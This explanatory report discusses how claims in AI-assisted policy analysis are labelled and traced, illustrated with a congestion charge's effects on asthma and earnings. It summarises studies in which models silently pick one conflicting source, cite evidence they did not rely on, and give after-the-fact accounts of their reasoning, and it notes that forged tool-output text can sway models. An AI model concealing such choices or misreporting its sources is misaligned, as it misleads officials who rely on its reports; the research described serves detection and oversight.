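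Other assumptions concern conditions that the analysis holds fixed. The researchers estimated what would have happened without the tax by comparing Stockholm with other Swedish city centres, as the Swedish research institute SNS explains in *Air quality and children's health* (2021). This assumes that Stockholm would otherwise have changed in the same way as those cities. For pollution, the timing supports this assumption. Pollution fell during a trial of the tax, rose somewhat after the trial ended, and then fell and stayed lower once the tax became permanent. An unrelated change would be unlikely to follow the same dates.

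The asthma result is less certain, because attacks fell more gradually. Nicholas Sanders, an outside economist quoted in Inside Science, urged caution about an early estimate of a 45 percent fall, because other factors might have affected asthma in Stockholm and the researchers could not control for all of them. He still considered the study solid evidence that congestion pricing can help children's health.

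A prediction for another city depends on more conditions staying the same. If many drivers there own electric cars when the charge begins, the same fall in traffic will remove less exhaust than it did in Stockholm. The phrase "all else being equal" technically covers this, but an official reading it wouldn't know to look up how many cars are electric.

There can also be unstated assumptions between two links. The asthma result from Stockholm is for children up to the age of five, while the next link is about missed school. Most of those children were too young for school, so the chain holds only if their improvement lasts until they start or if older children benefit too. A checker that examined each link separately could miss this change of population.

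### A silent choice between sources

Suppose the model also retrieves a study of a second city, where a charge had no effect on asthma. If the model bases its prediction on the Stockholm study alone, the prediction depends on the assumption that Stockholm is the better guide. A reader who sees only the finished text will not know that the model chose between two studies.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied such choices in Qwen 0.8B, a very small language model. They gave it 1,500 questions, each with two documents that contained incompatible answers, and told it to describe any disagreement. In one example, the first document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the second to 1989. The model answered 1989 and did not mention the other date. Another language model sorted the answers into five groups:

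| Answer | Share of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| Gave one side without disclosing the conflict | 47.1% |
| Described the conflict and left it open | 22.4% |
| Described the conflict but favoured one side | 12.9% |
| Stopped before it was complete | 12.1% |
| Was weak or unclear | 5.5% |

The model disclosed the conflict in only 35.3 percent of its answers, although the prompt had asked for exactly that.

Assefa and Cho also examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it generates text. They found a pattern in a middle layer that almost perfectly separated answers based on the first document from answers based on the second. In a test on 200 prompts, 51.5 percent of answers followed the second document. Strengthening the pattern raised this to 74.7 percent of the answers that followed either document, and reversing it lowered the figure to 32.2 percent. A random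 change of the same kind had almost no effect. The pattern therefore seems to influence the choice of document as well as reflect it.

The signal for whether the model would disclose the conflict was weaker, and it was clearest in a later layer. Assefa and Cho conclude that choosing a source and reporting the disagreement are separate processes. Adjusting the later signals made the model acknowledge the conflict in 46 of the 109 cases where the prompt alone had failed. A second small model, Gemma 3 1B, had a similar pattern for choosing a source, but changing that pattern altered few answers.

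These percentages do not apply to the much larger models that a city would use. The conflicts were also mostly short factual ones, in which at most one answer could be right. Two studies of congestion charges can disagree because the cities differ, and both can be correct. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction to report conflicts can fail without leaving any sign in the answer. A safer procedure is to list the relevant passages before the model writes, then check whether the analysis accounts for those that disagree. The assumptions field can then state the choice and the reason, such as "Stockholm is the better guide because its public transport is more like ours".

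### Toulmin's six parts

Toulmin's model of argument, used earlier to separate grounds from warrants, has six parts. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a proposal for protected bike lanes. The last column applies the parts to the asthma claim.

| Part | Bike lanes | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The city should add protected bike lanes | The charge will reduce asthma attacks among young children here |
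| Grounds, the evidence | Streets with these lanes have fewer cyclist injuries | Attacks fell in Stockholm after the tax |
| Warrant, the rule that makes the evidence relevant | Safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes | Traffic pollution triggers attacks in both cities, so less traffic will help in both |
| Backing, the support for the warrant | Safety studies and design guidelines | Medical research on exhaust and asthma |
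| Qualifier, a limit on strength or scope | Especially on busy urban routes | Probably, and only after several years |
| Rebuttal, a condition under which the claim may fail | Where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access | If most cars here are already electric |

The model makes each hidden assumption explicit. The step from evidence to claim becomes the warrant, and a condition that might change becomes a rebuttal. A conflicting study can also be a rebuttal, so it stays visible even if the analyst gives it less weight. Readers can then disagree with one part of the argument. For example, an official might accept the Stockholm results but reject the warrant because pollution in the official's own city comes mainly from a port.

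### GroundWork's graph and its expert study

Vink and colleagues built these parts into a working system, GroundWork, which stores an argument as two connected graphs. A language model creates the first, the corpus graph, by extracting claims, grounds, warrants and the other parts from the user's documents and linking each to its passage. This graph does not change during the analysis. The second, the inquiry graph, holds the user's current argument. Its nodes can refer to the corpus graph or contain new text, and each records where it came from and whether the user has confirmed, questioned or rejected it. Typed arrows connect the nodes, so a warrant can support the step to a claim but cannot appear as evidence for it.

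Humans control 12 of the system's 13 operations. The language model controls the other, which records a suggestion, such as a missing warrant or a rebuttal. The suggestion enters the inquiry graph only if a human accepts it with an operation called PROMOTE. Acceptance shows that a person agreed with the suggestion, not that it has a source, so a label should record the two separately.

The user can also set a piece of evidence aside and see how this affects the claim. If the change affects a summary that the model wrote earlier, GroundWork marks the summary as stale. In one scenario, a lawyer examines whether the US Air Force's failure to report a man's criminal record caused a later mass shooting. When she sets aside an inspector general's report, half of the supporting evidence disappears, and she can see which parts of the causal argument other documents still support.

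A medical scenario is closer to the problem with the Stockholm study. A researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes. The system finds sixteen supporting items and four opposing ones, but twelve of the sixteen come from four studies of mice. In the clinical trial, tumours responded in 27.7 percent of patients given the new drug with an existing treatment, compared with 36.0 percent of those given the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to patients. None of the papers states this warrant, so GroundWork labels it inferred. The researcher then limits her claim to mice. The count alone would have suggested strong support, even though most of that support depended on the unstated warrant.

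Vink and colleagues wrote these scenarios to demonstrate the system. They also interviewed four professionals from their own networks: a consulting data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. Each joined a video session of about an hour that included a guided walkthrough. All four recognised the parts of an argument from their work but assembled them in different orders. The lawyer usually starts with the claim, while the analyst gathers pieces until the overall picture is clear. The executive took "backing" to mean their own general knowledge and "grounds" to mean a new piece of information, which does not quite match the system's definitions.

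The participants also judged how much each piece of evidence should count, which cannot be determined from its place in the graph. The lawyer weighed evidence by the level of the court and the date of the case, and the immunologist by whether a paper had passed peer review. The analyst worried about losing control, because working through documents by hand was also a way of learning what was in them. Nobody measured whether people reached better conclusions with GroundWork. Vink and colleagues acknowledge that GroundWork has limited support for claims that hold only if another condition is met, which is a serious gap for causal chains.

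### The key assumptions check

A detailed graph could contain dozens of assumptions, and few officials have time to investigate them all. Intelligence analysts use a method called the key assumptions check to find the important ones. They write down their conclusion and list what they have taken for granted, including things that seemed too obvious to mention. They then ask why each assumption should be true and what would happen to the conclusion if it were false. The key assumptions are the ones that must be true for the conclusion to hold.

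For the prediction about asthma, the list might include these:

- Drivers have another way to travel.
- The council will not exempt most vehicles.
- Cars cause much of the pollution that children breathe.
- The city will keep publishing its pollution figures.

The prediction could fail if any of the first three were false. The last is not a key assumption, because attacks could fall whether or not anyone publishes the figures, though the figures are needed to check the prediction. The analysts would then look for signs that one of the first three is failing, and could use those signs as the watch conditions from the previous section.

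The practice has a long history in intelligence work. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), a blog post about a well-known CIA book, MacEachin, a senior manager at the agency, called such assumptions "linchpins" and insisted that analysts spell them out. Checking assumptions is now one of several "structured analytic techniques" that the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends for dealing with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind.

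Evidence that structured analytic techniques improve analysis is limited. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest, but some still did not make their key assumptions clear. Better analysts may also be more likely to use the techniques. RAND proposed controlled experiments to measure their effect.

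### Rules for carrying labels

Once each link has a label, the conclusion of the chain needs one too. These rules derive it from the labels of the links:

| Field | Label for the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Kind | No stronger than the weakest necessary link |
| Source | The sources of all the links |
| Assumptions | The assumptions of all the links |
| Likelihood | The product of the links' likelihoods, each conditional on the earlier links |
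| Confidence | No higher than the lowest confidence among the links |
| Time horizon | The delays of the links added together |

The first rule applies only to necessary links. If two independent studies support the same prediction and one turns out to be worthless, the other still supports it. But in the congestion-charge chain, the charge affects earnings by that route only if every link holds, so excellent evidence on traffic cannot make up for a guess about school attendance.

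Deriving other claims from a guess does not turn the guess into evidence. Suppose the model guesses that each child will miss two fewer days of school and calculates that 10,000 children will gain 20,000 days. The multiplication is correct and the reader can check it, but the result is still speculation. If the city publishes the report and another model retrieves it a year later, the figure may no longer look like speculation, because the new analysis could cite an official document for it. To prevent this, the original label has to stay attached to the number whenever it is reused.

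### A formal version of the rules

*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, September 2026) sets out similar rules for retrieval systems that store facts in a graph. It puts each statement in one of three strata. Base statements have direct support from a source the system has admitted. Derived statements follow from base statements by declared rules, and each carries a record of its derivation that software can check. Everything else is a hypothesis, including anything a language model proposes.

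No similarity score, prediction or assertion by a language model can move a statement out of the hypothesis stratum. That requires new evidence or a valid derivation. This rule is hard to apply in the many systems that use a language model to extract facts from documents. Wang and Wu therefore separate the question of whether a passage asserts a fact from the question of whether a model predicts that it does. The model may propose a fact and its passage, but an independent checker, such as a human curator or a second extractor, must confirm that the passage asserts the fact before the fact enters the base.

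Wang and Wu prove that replacing the language model or any other learned component can change which certified facts the system finds, but not the standard a fact must meet to be certified. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from the design, but the guarantee is still useful for a city that changes its model every year. It does not cover errors in the sources or the rules. Wang and Wu describe their paper as "entirely theoretical", and they have not shown that a working system would give better answers.

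PAGR has no stratum for stated assumptions, so an inference that depends on one would be a hypothesis unless someone could establish the assumption as a fact. On a strict reading, even the prediction that traffic will fall in a new city is a hypothesis, because "what happened in Stockholm will happen elsewhere" is not a valid general rule. In the more lenient label record, the prediction can be labelled an inference as long as the assumption is stated beside it.

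PAGR also does not treat a path through the graph as proof that its two ends are related. Software can follow a path to find facts, but it can connect the first item to the last only if a declared rule allows it. The rule "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" would be unsafe, as the earlier example of cold, blood pressure and stroke showed. Five well-supported links would therefore not establish that a charge raises earnings. Someone would also have to check that the links concern the same people and that each effect is large enough to produce the next.

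### The congestion-charge chain with its labels

The table below labels the whole chain for a city that introduces a charge in 2027. The likelihoods are invented for illustration, and each is conditional on all the earlier links having held. The traffic figure comes from Pollution Free Cities' *What are the Health Benefits of Congestion Pricing?* (2017), a blog post that summarises an early version of the Stockholm study and gives the fall in traffic as 25 percent.

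| Claim | Kind | Source | Main assumption | Likelihood | Confidence | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The charge reduces traffic | Inference | Pollution Free Cities, on Stockholm | Drivers here have other ways to travel, as in Stockholm | 0.95 | Low; one city, second-hand figure | Three months |
| 2. Less traffic reduces air pollution | Inference | Simeonova and colleagues | Cars cause a similar share of pollution here | 0.9 | Medium; natural experiment in one city | One year |
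| 3. Cleaner air reduces asthma attacks among young children | Inference | Simeonova and colleagues | Pollution was the mechanism in Stockholm | 0.7 | Medium to low; other factors possible | Five years |
| 4. Fewer attacks reduce missed school | Speculation | None retrieved | The benefit lasts until school age | 0.5 | Low | The children's school years |
| 5. Better attendance raises adult earnings | Speculation | None retrieved | The extra days are enough to affect earnings | 0.2 | Very low | From about 2050 |

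Every link is a prediction about a new city, so none is labelled retrieved evidence. The findings from Stockholm are retrieved evidence, and the first three links are inferences from them. "None retrieved" in the last two rows means only that this example includes no retrieved evidence for those links. Researchers may well have studied both, and a search could change their labels to inference.

Readers can also use the labels to decide what to do next. Software that flags rows with an extreme likelihood but low confidence would flag the first row, because a second-hand figure from one city is weak evidence for a likelihood of 0.95. Traffic counts from several cities with charges would be stronger evidence.

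### What a likelihood of 0.06 means

The likelihood of the whole path is the product of the five figures:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05985, or about 0.06

This is the probability that every link holds, so that the charge raises adult earnings through this sequence of effects. It is much lower than the likelihood of any single link. Even if all five links had a likelihood of 0.9, the product would be only 0.59. A reader who finds each step convincing can therefore overestimate the likelihood of the whole chain, an error related to the conjunction fallacy.

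The probability alone does not indicate the size of the effect. Suppose asthma causes 5 percent of absences and the charge reduces those absences by a fifth. Total absences would fall by 1 percent, which might be too little to visibly affect earnings. This is another reason to give each link a threshold, such as a fall of at least 5 percent in pollution.

The product is also much more sensitive to some figures than to others. Raising the first likelihood from 0.95 to 1 would increase the product only from 0.060 to 0.063, while raising the last from 0.2 to 0.4 would double it. A city that wanted a better estimate of the effect on earnings should therefore start with the last link, even though traffic is easier to study.

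#### Why the likelihoods must be conditional

The 0.7 for the third link is the probability that asthma attacks fall if traffic and pollution have already fallen. The overall probability that attacks fall by this route is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.60. An analyst who put 0.60 in the third row by mistake would count the doubts about traffic and pollution twice, and the first three links would multiply to 0.51.

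Links can also share an assumption. Suppose two links each have an overall likelihood of 0.8, and both will hold if the council grants few exemptions and fail if it grants many. Because they hold or fail together, the probability that both hold is 0.8, not the 0.64 given by multiplying 0.8 by 0.8. With conditional likelihoods, the second link would have a likelihood of 1 given that the first holds, and the product would correctly be 0.8.

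If the five figures in the table were overall probabilities instead of conditional ones, the likelihood of the path could be anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on how the links were related. When a model supplies the figures, the question therefore needs to include the condition, as in "If pollution falls by 10 percent because of the charge, how likely is it that asthma attacks will fall?" Without the "if" clause, the answer would be an overall probability.

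#### Other routes to the same effect

The charge could also raise earnings in other ways, so 0.06 is not the probability that it raises them at all. Peter Nilsson, one of the Stockholm researchers, notes in SNS's *Children in poor families more severely affected by poor air quality* that air pollution also affects children's cognitive development. Cleaner air might therefore help children learn even if they never had asthma.

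Suppose that, once the air is cleaner, this second route has a likelihood of 0.12. The remaining three links of the asthma route have a combined likelihood of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.07. If the two routes are independent from that point on, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.12) = 0.18

Both routes also depend on the charge reducing traffic and pollution, which has a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. The probability that the charge raises earnings by at least one route is therefore 0.855 × 0.18, or about 0.16. That is more than twice the original figure, although none of the five links has changed.

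Some routes could work in the opposite direction. For example, the charge might leave parents who must drive with less money to spend on their children. So 0.16 cannot be read as the probability that the children will earn more on balance. To estimate that probability, the analyst would also need the size of each effect.

### Withdrawing an assumption

Suppose the official learns that the city's bus network is poor and withdraws the assumption that drivers have other ways to travel. This does not prove that they have none. It means that the analysis can no longer rely on the assumption, so the first link loses its derivation from Stockholm and becomes speculation. Suppose also that its likelihood falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The labels on links 2 to 5 stay the same, because each describes what would happen if the earlier links held. But the conclusion at each stage of the chain has to change:

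| Conclusion, by this route | Kind before | Kind after | Likelihood before | Likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic falls | Inference | Speculation | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Pollution falls | Inference | Speculation | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Asthma attacks fall | Inference | Speculation | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Children miss less school | Speculation | Speculation | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Adult earnings rise | Speculation | Speculation | 0.06 | 0.03 |

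The Stockholm findings keep their evidence label, since the quality of this city's buses has no bearing on what happened there.

Withdrawing a different assumption would weaken the conclusion less. If the official doubts that pollution was the mechanism in Stockholm, the third link becomes speculation. But the researchers also measured the tax's effect on asthma directly, so the official can still predict fewer attacks by assuming that whatever reduced them in Stockholm will also operate here. That assumption is harder to defend when the mechanism is unknown, but with it the conclusion about asthma remains an inference.

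Wang and Wu's method for retracting facts can find such changes automatically. They give each base fact a letter, multiply the letters of facts that a derivation needs together, and add the results for alternative derivations. The same notation can include assumptions, although Wang and Wu use it only for admitted facts. Let s stand for the Stockholm study, d for the assumption that drivers have other ways to travel, p for a similar share of pollution from cars, m for pollution as the mechanism, and w for the assumption that whatever worked there will work here. The support for "asthma attacks will fall" is then:

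s × d × p × m + s × d × w

The software withdraws an assumption by setting its letter to 0 and the others to 1. If m is 0, the second term remains and the claim keeps its label. If d is 0, both terms become 0 and the claim loses its support. The result shows only whether a derivation remains, so the likelihood still requires the separate calculation above.

Both terms also contain s, so retracting the Stockholm study would remove all support for the claim. A good study of another city would add a term without s. Wang and Wu recommend keeping such duplicate support for this reason, even when a system could derive the same fact without it.

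## Who attaches the labels: the model, the software around it, or an outside service

In the congestion-charge chain, the link from cleaner air to fewer asthma attacks is labelled an inference, with the Stockholm study as its source. The model could write these labels as it composes the analysis, the software running the model could assign or check them, or an outside service could trace the claims after the city publishes the analysis. Each has different information to work from.

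| Who labels | What it has to go on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Everything in its input and the text it has written so far | It names a source that did not produce the claim |
| The software around the model | A log of searches, opened pages and calculations | It approves a label that only has the right form |
| An outside service | The published text, the cited sources and other publications | It reconstructs an origin that the claim never had |

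### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the 29 October 2026 version of its document, the Model Spec, has five underlying values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

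Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also describes the Spec's example about assumptions. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. This is close to a stated assumption in the label record. But people know their own priorities and can correct a mistake at once, whereas an official may not know how many drivers could take the bus instead.

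*On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the headings of the Model Spec's February 2025 version. Both were at the guideline level, the weakest in the document, while "Do not lie" was at the stronger user level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so a sharp change in OpenAI's approach to uncertainty seems unlikely.

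None of these accounts mentions a label for each claim. Infobae reports that OpenAI has also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style so that the form of an answer follows the user's preferences. A city that wants all seven fields will therefore have to ask for them, and it can't assume that the model will comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented the company's tests of how well its models follow the Spec in March, before the latest revision.

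*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its summary mentions "high standards of honesty" but no format for individual claims. General honesty would not be enough for the official, because a model could honestly present all five links of the congestion-charge chain as probable without identifying which ones rest on studies.

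### What a model can report about its own claims

The model can point to the origin of a claim when that origin is in its input. If the input contains numbered passages, the model can give the number of the passage that reports a fall in asthma attacks, and a reader can check that passage. The model can also point to a sentence the user wrote or show the steps of a calculation.

A model cannot trace what it learned in training to its sources, because training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time over a vast collection of texts and normally leaves no record connecting a later sentence to a particular document. If someone asks the model where it learned that exhaust fumes aggravate asthma, it may name a paper, but it generates that name in the same way as the rest of its answer.

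Even when a passage is in its input, a model cannot establish that the passage led it to make a claim, so it may cite a passage that fits a claim it would have made anyway. GenProve trains a model to name how its sources support its claims, but this does not solve the problem, because the reward measures agreement with reference labels rather than whether a source led to the claim.

A model can also judge a piece of evidence to be wrong and still use it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied this in twelve models and more than ten million trials. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, although the correct answer is 127. In some trials, models judged whether a proposed answer was valid. In separate trials, they answered the question themselves after seeing the proposal. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected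 a proposal still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when they had to answer. On some science problems, the rate reached 99.4 percent.

The researchers also altered the models' activations. In Llama, they could read the model's verdict on a proposal from its activations, but strengthening or weakening that signal left the answer effectively unchanged. In Gemma, altering the corresponding signal did affect the answer. When an intervention changed the answer, the model's stated verdict could then change to match.

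If an official asks the model whether it relied on the Stockholm study, the reply may therefore be a plausible account that fits the finished answer. Kawada and Kellis used problems with definite answers, and the gap differed between Llama and Gemma. But the results are a good reason not to treat a model's account of its reasoning as a record of what happened.

### Receipts for tool calls

The software around the model can log which web pages the model received, without relying on the model's own account. A language model cannot open a web page by itself. It generates a request, and a program called the runtime fetches the page and can record it.

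Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built a checking system called NabaOS on this principle. Whenever the runtime uses a tool, it writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and key facts such as prices or email senders. The receipt also contains hashes of the input and output, which are short codes calculated from the text that change if the text changes even slightly. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to, so the model cannot forge one.

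The model receives the tool's output, the receipt number, and a prompt to write an answer and tag each factual claim with a receipt number and one of six categories. Basu adapted the categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies sources of knowledge. The table applies them to the congestion charge.

| Category | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | The search returned three studies | Whether the receipt records three |
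| Inference | The charge will reduce asthma attacks here | Whether the premises are in the tool output |
| Comparison or analogy | This city resembles Stockholm | Whether the comparison is valid |
| External source | A study found fewer attacks in Stockholm | Whether the runtime fetched the study |
| Absence | The search found nothing on school attendance | Whether the search returned no results |
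| Ungrounded | Shops in the centre will close | Nothing; it flags the claim |

The absence category would be a useful addition to the label record. An entry such as "None retrieved" means little if the agent never searched, and a receipt can prove that it did. But a search with badly chosen terms can also return nothing, so an empty result does not show that no study exists. The ungrounded category is less helpful because it combines speculation with stated assumptions.

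Claude supplied the tags about 92 percent of the time, GPT-4 about 88 percent and open models about 85 percent. These figures don't measure whether the tags were correct. NabaOS treats an answer without tags as entirely ungrounded, but it can still detect some errors in the answer, such as a count that differs from the receipt.

#### How many errors the receipts caught

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, with simulated tools. A third of the answers were clean, and the rest each contained one of six kinds of deliberate error. NabaOS detected 91 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean answers. The best alternative, a classifier that looked for statistical signs of error, detected 68 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent.

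| Deliberate error | Detected by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that nothing was found when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Citation of a page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The test had the same number of cases of each kind, so these six rates should average 91 percent, but they average about 87. The rates by language do average about 91 percent. Both breakdowns cover the same cases, so at least one of them is wrong.

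A bigger limitation is that Basu inserted the kinds of error that the receipts were designed to catch, and acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. Answers rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7 percent of the time, but that figure would change with the number and kind of errors in the test. Ungrounded claims were correct 71.2 percent of the time, so a claim without a source can still be true.

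An inference presented as fact is the most relevant error for a consequence analysis, and NabaOS depends partly on the model's own tag to detect it. If the model tags an inference as direct tool output, the software must rely on a rougher comparison between the claim and the receipt. Even when the tag is right, the software checks only that the premises exist. For the link between cleaner air and asthma, it could confirm that the runtime had fetched the Stockholm study, but not whether pollution was the mechanism there or whether the result would hold in another city.

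Receipts also work best with orderly data. A program can easily extract the number of emails in an inbox, but a study of congestion pricing may report a dozen effects for different ages and years, and someone would have to decide in advance which effects the receipt should record. A developer who copied the published design should also extend the signature to cover the number of results and the extracted facts. Basu writes that the signature protects the number of results, but the formula in the paper includes neither.

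A city that buys a deep research agent from another company may not control the runtime. In that case, NabaOS fetches the cited pages again, repeats calculations, looks for impossible dates and compares important facts with independent sources. Fetching a page again can reveal an invented address, but it cannot show that the agent read the page before writing.

### Why text cannot prove its own origin

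The secret key is necessary because anyone can write text that looks like a receipt. Kawada and Kellis distinguish claimed provenance, the information in a message about its source, from authenticated provenance, which something outside the message confirms. They also derive formal limits on how well a model can identify a source.

Such limits generally arise because a model can't reliably tell from text alone where the text came from. Suppose its input contains the line "Search result: asthma attacks fell by 10 percent". The line could come from the search program, or from a web page whose author typed it to mislead AI systems. The model receives the same characters in both cases. If 80 percent of such lines come from the search program, the probability that this one did remains 80 percent however closely the model examines it. Surrounding text might provide a clue, but a forger can imitate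 that too.

Models nevertheless respond to the claimed source. Kawada and Kellis describe a model's preference between two answers with a simple equation:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the evidence

The log-odds are the logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than the other. The weight w is how much of its initial preference the model keeps, and it would be 1 for a model that followed the rules of probability. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was larger when a user proposed a number than when a tool reported the same number, so the stated source alone affected how firmly the model kept its first answer. An attacker could exploit this by presenting a false figure as the output of a tool.

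A signature lets the software detect the forgery, because only a program with the key can produce the right code. But the signature does not guarantee that the content is true. If a database contains a false asthma figure, the runtime will sign a valid receipt for it.

### A hazard generator that requires labels

Software can also specify which labels the model must provide and hold back any report that lacks them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that does this for hazard analysis. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for working out how a system such as an automatic brake could cause harm. Engineers start with the losses they want to avoid and identify hazards that could lead to them. They then look for unsafe control actions that could create those hazards, and write constraints to prevent them.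 A mistake at one stage affects the next, as in a causal chain.

A control action, such as braking, can be unsafe in four ways. The controller might not brake when it should, brake when that is dangerous, brake at the wrong moment, or brake for too short or too long a time. For each action, the software creates a slot for each of these possibilities, and the model has to fill it with a specific danger or explain why none applies. Two controllers with three actions each would have 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 slots. A tool for consequence analysis could likewise create a slot for each field of the label record, so that the model could not leave out the time horizon unnoticed.

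The prompt contains 21 rules called Tool Principles. One requires the model to rate its confidence in each item as high, medium or low, give the evidence or reasoning behind it, and flag any item based on inference instead of established knowledge. Another requires a list of assumptions, but only at the end of the analysis, so a reader may not know which items depend on which assumption. None of the rules calls for a likelihood or a time horizon.

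When the model has finished, eight validators inspect the text. The paper gives two slightly different lists of them, but both include checks for:

- missing confidence levels
- vague words such as "adequate"
- overconfident claims, for instance that the analysis is complete
- cited standards that are not on a reference list
- a missing statement of limitations

If the validators find an error, the software does not produce a PDF or email the report. An engineer can override this by writing a reason, which the software saves. The engineer can always read the plain-text version and correct it. A city could use the same arrangement to keep a draft with empty fields from reaching the council while staff keep working on it.

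#### The 20 probes

Tetteh and colleagues tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfident verdicts. They ran each request three times under each of five versions of the prompt, for a total of 300 responses. Grades ranged from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe).

The mean grade rose from 1.03 with no rules to 1.85 with the Tool Principles, and the share of fully safe results rose from 10 to 80 percent. Adding further rules on matters such as logging and version control made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because single questions do not use those functions.

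Another version of the prompt contained only the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in 2023. Its mean grade was 1.05, about the same as with no rules. General principles in a prompt therefore seem to help little with this kind of task, although the experiment did not test training a model on them.

The gain is large, but it mainly shows that the model followed specific instructions. The rules prohibit many of the faults that the requests were meant to provoke, and the grading scale reflects the researchers' own idea of a safe answer. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers scored the responses independently. The experiment also did not test what readers of the labels would most want to know, whether high-confidence items were correct more often than low-confidence ones.

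#### What a pattern check cannot establish

The validators search for patterns in the text and check its structure. The label "Confidence: high" passes whether the item is based on a randomised experiment or on no evidence at all. If the model leaves the inference flag off a guess, the software cannot detect the omission.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself and produced 156 unsafe control actions. Each was linked to a hazard and a constraint, but the software guarantees those links by design, so their presence doesn't show that they are correct. Of the constraints, 118 cited a standard or another document. Checking a reference list can confirm that a standard exists, but someone still has to read the standard to find out whether it supports the constraint.

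Pattern matching also produces false positives. In a separate part of the study, a scanner searched for rules against releasing a report before validation. It wrongly reported one in an analysis of a car's emergency brake, because a passage about lane markings contained the words "failures were reported" and, later, "prior to release".

Software that compares models' answers by their wording can also miss agreement between them. The tool can run several models on the same system and compare their lists. It treats two items as the same if the words they share make up more than 40 percent of all the different words in the pair. "Driver ignores warning" and "driver disregards alert" share one word out of five, or 20 percent, so the tool would count them as a disagreement. Comparing meanings instead gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most types of item. A confidence level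 based on word overlap would therefore often be far too low.

The software around the model is better suited to downgrading labels than to upgrading them. If it has no record of retrieving a cited study, it can safely remove the label "retrieved evidence" until someone finds and reads the study. Even if it has a record, the claim must still be compared with the passage before the label is justified.

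### Tracing claims after publication

An outside service would start from the published text. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes one under the name "provenance tracing". Someone reading a news article, a research paper or a model's answer could select a claim and see the citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions in the method, and a reliability score for each step. The service would work roughly as follows:

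1. It splits the document into single claims and tags each one for context, originality and whether it is a factual claim or an opinion.
2. It follows the citations back to their sources and estimates likely connections where a citation is missing.
3. It scores the sources, looking for problems such as circular citations and conflicts of interest.
4. It stores the results in a public database, where others can endorse or dispute each connection.
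5. It lets readers browse the results and other programs use them.

The main advantage of an outside service is that it could follow a claim from one publication to another. If a second model cited the guessed total of 20,000 school days from the city's report, the software around that model would correctly record an official document as the source. An outside service could trace the figure back and find that the city had only a model's guess.

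An outside service would need the developer's help to trace a claim through a model's answer. Forethought notes that tracing is easy with retrieval-augmented generation, because the system already has the retrieved passages, but may be impossible with other systems. It suggests treating unsourced answers as weak sources, which would give developers a reason to provide better records.

That incentive could backfire, because a developer could earn more trust by attaching plausible citations to finished answers, which is easier than making the answers depend on evidence. A service that saw only the published text could check whether the sources supported the claims, but not whether the model had relied on those sources to produce its answer. To check that, it would also need the developer's logs or signed receipts. The signatures in NabaOS are unsuitable for this because the same secret key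 creates and checks them, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. Public-key signatures would avoid this problem because they use different keys for signing and checking.

Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to the service but expects several difficulties. One is that a language model's errors accumulate over many consecutive steps.

Cost also matters. Forethought estimates the cost of a related tool that would check each sentence for misleading rhetoric and misused citations. With 20 sentences per page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per sentence, one page would take 100,000 tokens. Thirty pages, about an hour's reading, would take 3 million. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that much to read the news, but it is a small expense for a city deciding on a congestion charge.

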